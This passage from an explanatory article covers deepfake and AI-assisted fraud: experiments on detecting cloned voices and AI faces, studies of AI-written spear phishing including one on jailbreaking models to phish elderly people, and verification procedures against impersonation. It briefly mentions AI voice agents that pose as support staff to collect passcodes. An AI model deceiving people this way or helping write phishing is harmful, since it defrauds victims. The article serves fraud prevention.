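| Phishing service that copies writing style | Yes, but only in writing | No, it drafts emails |
| AI voice agents that collect passcodes | No, they pose as support staff | Yes, within a script |
| OPCOPRO's chat personas | No, the people are invented | Apparently |
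| Live face-swapping | Yes, in appearance | No, a human does the talking |

None of them has all the features. In the 2026 report, whose data run to May, Check Point Research had not yet seen even a fully autonomous video caller, which is easier to build because it needn't resemble a real person. Cidon said in February that freely available technology would let him call a person's friends as a live deepfake, using a text-to-voice interface. That comes close in face and voice, but somebody would still have to decide what to say. In a January 2026 press release reproduced by KBI.Media, Finkelstein mentioned "early signs of autonomous techniques", but in reference to cyberattacks in general.

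The forecast of "just around the corner" gave no date. About fifteen months later, in July 2026, Check Point Research and Sophos published reports that describe no criminal digital twin, though neither covers the autumn of 2026. The idea looks less far-fetched than it did in 2025, because the style-copying phishing service already imitates people using their private correspondence, which a twin would also need. Lack of demand may be a bigger obstacle than the technology. If the Hong Kong police are right about Arup, the fake executives only had to give orders and end the meeting. A replica of someone's thinking would be most useful for deceiving people who know that person well and have time to talk, but fraudsters try hard to rush their victims.

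## Experiments on detecting fakes, and how to verify identity

Many people in experiments fail to spot fakes even though they can give them their full attention. Fraud victims have little time to study a voice or a face because fraudsters rush them.

### Cloned voices

In 2025 Check Point Research wrote that people "can no longer reliably distinguish" real voices from AI-generated ones. It cited a preprint of a study by Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. The researchers used a commercial tool to clone the voices of 220 American speakers, each from recordings of two prompts. They tested 604 online listeners with clips averaging about five seconds.

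In the first test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not mention AI. The median listener answered "same" every time when both clips were real recordings of one person, and 83% of the time when one clip was a clone. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%, so listeners weren't answering "same" to everything.

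The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. Half the clips were real, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, roughly 64% overall. That is better than chance but far from reliable, so Check Point Research's sentence is a fair summary.

Earlier experiments, mostly with older cloning tools, found accuracy of 70% to 80%, but more recent results are worse. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played 40 human voices and 40 clones to 50 listeners, who found that the clones could sound as real as the humans, though not more so. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) played the same recordings to 172 people aged 18 to 30,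 who classified only 54% of the voices correctly. Their confidence did not predict whether they were right.

Better technology may not explain the fall from 64% to 54%, because both sets of clones came from the same company's instant cloning tool. Lavan and colleagues had also removed breaths and other noises from all their recordings, and chosen human recordings without obvious mistakes. These choices probably made the real speakers sound less human. Removing the breaths also casts doubt on one of the few practical tips from this research. Ivory and colleagues found that listeners who said they had paid attention to breathing did slightly better, but most of the breathing should already have been gone.

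A real phone call could be harder or easier than these tests. It is harder because nobody warns the victim that the voice may be fake. It may be easier because it lasts longer than five seconds. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips that combined the two, though the researchers couldn't separate the effect of length from that of spontaneity. They suggested asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. (One of them, Hany Farid, co-founded a company that develops tools for detecting AI-generated content, so he has a commercial interest in the finding that people do badly.)

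All three studies used speakers whom the listeners had presumably never met, so they are good evidence about a stranger's voice, or one heard briefly on television. They didn't test whether a clone would fool the speaker's sister or a colleague of ten years.

### Where the 41% came from

In the 2026 report, Check Point Research wrote that "trained super-recognizers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, had correctly flagged only 41% of AI-generated faces, and ordinary viewers 30%. The report links these figures to a paper in the *British Journal of Psychology* by James Dunn and colleagues, but that paper's main results are different. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 36 super-recognizers judged 200 faces, half of them real, and got 57.3% right. The 89 other participants got 50.7%, about what guessing would give.

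The 41% and 30% match the scores of untrained people in a different study, *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, by Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025). Separate groups first had about five minutes of practice, in which the researchers pointed out typical flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and told them whether their answers were right. After this training, super-recognizers caught 64% of the fakes and ordinary viewers caught 51%.

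Neither the trained nor the untrained scores mean much alone. Somebody who calls every face fake will catch 100% of the fakes, so the share of real faces that people wrongly call fake matters just as much. Gray and colleagues combined the two rates in a standard measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(fakes caught) − z(real faces called fake)

Here z converts each percentage into a position on the normal distribution. A d′ of zero means the viewer cannot tell real faces from fake ones, and a negative value means the viewer calls real faces fake more often than fake ones. The last column below is approximate, worked back from the published averages.

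| Group | Fakes caught | d′ | Real faces called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognizers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | about 37% |
| Ordinary viewers, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | about 46% |
| Super-recognizers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | about 36% |
| Ordinary viewers, trained | 51% | −0.07 | about 51% |

(The 30% in Check Point's version comes from a second group of untrained ordinary viewers, who did about equally badly.)

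Training therefore gave super-recognizers a moderate ability to spot the fakes. Ordinary viewers were no longer systematically wrong after training, but they were still guessing. Check Point Research's mistake makes training super-recognizers look useless, when it helped them considerably. The correct figures for ordinary viewers still support the report's argument fairly well, because most employees are not super-recognizers.

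Even super-recognizers' advantage may not last, because it depended on visible flaws and better software produces fewer of them. Dunn's team had screened out images with obvious flaws. UNSW's press release, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, suggests that the skill can't easily be taught. Scores probably also depend on which software made the faces. Ivory and colleagues used a different type of image generator, and their participants classified 65% of the faces correctly after brief training with labelled examples.

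### From still faces to video calls

These experiments are most relevant to fake profile pictures, such as those of the invented investors in the OPCOPRO groups. They reveal less about video calls, because the artificial faces were still images of people who don't exist. Viewers couldn't compare them with someone they knew, or watch them move, speak or answer questions.

Knowing a person's face may not help much in spotting a fake photograph of them. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025) used ChatGPT to create new pictures of celebrities, and people could not tell them from real ones. The paper suggests that the software may do best with very famous people, presumably because it has learned from more pictures of them. A company's finance director might be harder to imitate this way.

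Evidence on video is mixed. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which viewers did only slightly better than chance with clips of people talking, and a large study in which viewers identified fake political speeches at least 80% of the time. Gray and colleagues cite an experiment in which super-recognizers were no better than other people at spotting deepfake videos. Watching a clip also differs from taking part in a call, where an employee can ask questions.

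### AI-written phishing

Experiments on phishing can measure what people do as well as what they notice. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, a 2024 paper by Fred Heiding and colleagues, reports an experiment on spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular person. The researchers divided 101 participants into four groups and recorded how many clicked a link in an email. The click rate was 12% for generic phishing emails and 54% for emails tailored by human experts. It was also 54% when AI did all the work, including researching the recipient online, and 56% when a person checked and improved the AI's work.

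With about 25 people in each group, the difference between 54% and 56% is too small to be meaningful. The gap between tailored and generic emails is much too large to be chance. AI therefore matched the experts without their labour, as expected from Check Point's economic argument about quality and quantity. But clicking a link is a much smaller step than sending money, and the participants had no colleague or payment procedure to stop them.

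In a 2025 follow-up by Heiding and Simon Lermen, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, AI-written emails deceived 11% of 108 older volunteers. The emails differed from those sent to the first group, so this doesn't show that older people are more careful. An 11% success rate would be excellent for a criminal who can send thousands of messages at almost no cost.

### Checking an urgent payment request

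If people can't reliably detect fakes, they need checks that work even when the fake is perfect. Check Point's advice has moved in this direction. In its 2025 launch announcement, the company recommended layered identity checks that account for impersonation by text, voice and video, but in the report's chapter on social engineering it recommended only "additional authentication measures". In the more specific 2026 chapter, Check Point Research recommends verification through a separate channel, secure digital credentials and stronger tests that a live person is present. Fred Streefland, not Finkelstein, wrote the report's closing recommendations.

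Suppose an employee in a finance department gets a video call from someone who looks and sounds like the chief executive. The caller wants €900,000 sent to a new account within the hour for a secret deal. The employee should end the call, even if the face and voice seem perfect, and ring the chief executive on a number from the company directory. The fraudster may have supplied any number given in the call or in an email that came with it. On the second call, the employee should confirm the amount, recipient and account number, as well as ask whether the first call was real.

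A second person should then check the payment independently before approving it. If fraudsters could deceive one approver in ten, about one attempt in a hundred would get past two approvers who checked separately. If the second simply accepted the first one's account of the call, the figure would stay close to one in ten. Seeing more colleagues in the same meeting doesn't count as extra approval either. The Arup employee saw several apparent colleagues, but all of them appeared through the fraudsters' video link. At the New York investment firm that nearly lost $2.85 million, the operations department had not been exposed to the deception and stopped the transfer.

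Fraudsters can also fake the verification step, as they did in the Crosetto calls. A caller posing as a ministry official asked at least one company to call back on a Belgian number, which would have felt like a real check but connected to the gang. Calling the defence ministry's public switchboard would have been safer, and even someone who had never met the minister could have done it.

### The Ferrari question

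In July 2024 an executive at Ferrari received WhatsApp messages from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Bloomberg reported that they came from an unfamiliar number and concerned a confidential acquisition. The impostor then phoned, convincingly imitating Vigna's southern Italian accent, and said the matter was too sensitive for his usual phone. The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the intonation and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

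The caller's accent had passed as genuine, so the question worked because it tested something other than sound. It was a good question because the answer was recent, private and probably not written anywhere the caller could search. A birthday or a pet's name would have been much weaker. Anyone can use a question at once, but even a good one is less secure than ringing back, because a criminal who has broken into a mailbox may find the answer there, and the real boss may have forgotten it.

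### Where the checks fail

Checking a request through a second channel works only if that channel is safe. UNC1069 wrote to its victim from an executive's hijacked Telegram account, so a reply on Telegram asking "Is this really you?" would have gone to the attackers. Criminals can also take over a phone number by persuading the phone company to transfer it. Calling a known number is still much better than trusting the original message, but for very large payments a company might reasonably insist on meeting in person.

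One-time passcodes are a weak second channel, because a caller can talk the customer into reading one aloud. A digital credential, typically a secret key stored on a phone or computer, avoids this. The bank sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the key, and the bank checks the signature. The owner never sees the key, so can't read it to anyone. But the signature proves only that somebody has the device and can unlock it. An employee who believes a fraudster's story may still use a genuine key to approve a fraudulent payment.

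Tests for a live person have a similar gap. They may ask someone to turn their head, for example, to rule out a photograph. According to Check Point Research, criminals already have tools that feed false video directly into the verification camera. The tests can also miss an impostor using live face-swapping, because the impostor is a live person.

Checks also take time. Most urgent requests from a boss are presumably genuine, and if a company held up every payment, its staff would soon ignore the rule. The company can limit the delay by requiring the full procedure only for large sums and new bank details, although fraudsters who learn the threshold may ask for slightly less. Managers also have to accept being hung up on, because an employee who expects to be punished for doubting the chief executive probably won't call back to check.

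Private individuals have no finance department or second approver. A parent who hears what sounds like their kidnapped child may find it very hard to hang up. In December 2024, the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word. This takes little effort and works over any channel, if everyone remembers the word under stress and nobody has sent it in a message. Failing that, the parent can use another phone to call the child, the school or another relative.

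### What a familiar voice is still worth

The 2026 chapter claims that a voice or face "can no longer be trusted as proof of identity", and also makes the weaker claim that neither is enough alone. In the first voice test, listeners answered "same" 100% of the time for the real speaker, 83% for a clone and 11% for another person with a similar voice. This suggests that a matching voice is still good evidence against an ordinary impostor, but almost no evidence against one using cloning software.

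How much this matters depends on how likely a clone is in the first place. Suppose that half of all calls demanding a secret, urgent transfer come from fraudsters with cloned voices, and the rest are genuine. After the listener recognises the voice, the chance that it is a clone is

(0.5 × 0.83) ÷ (0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 1.00) ≈ 45%

so recognising the voice has lowered the risk only from 50% to 45%. For that kind of call the stronger claim is close to right, at least when the listener doesn't know the speaker well. If only one call in 10,000 involved a clone, as might be true of everyday calls between relatives, the listener could safely go on trusting the voice. The weaker claim holds in both situations, and it is enough to justify ringing back before sending money.
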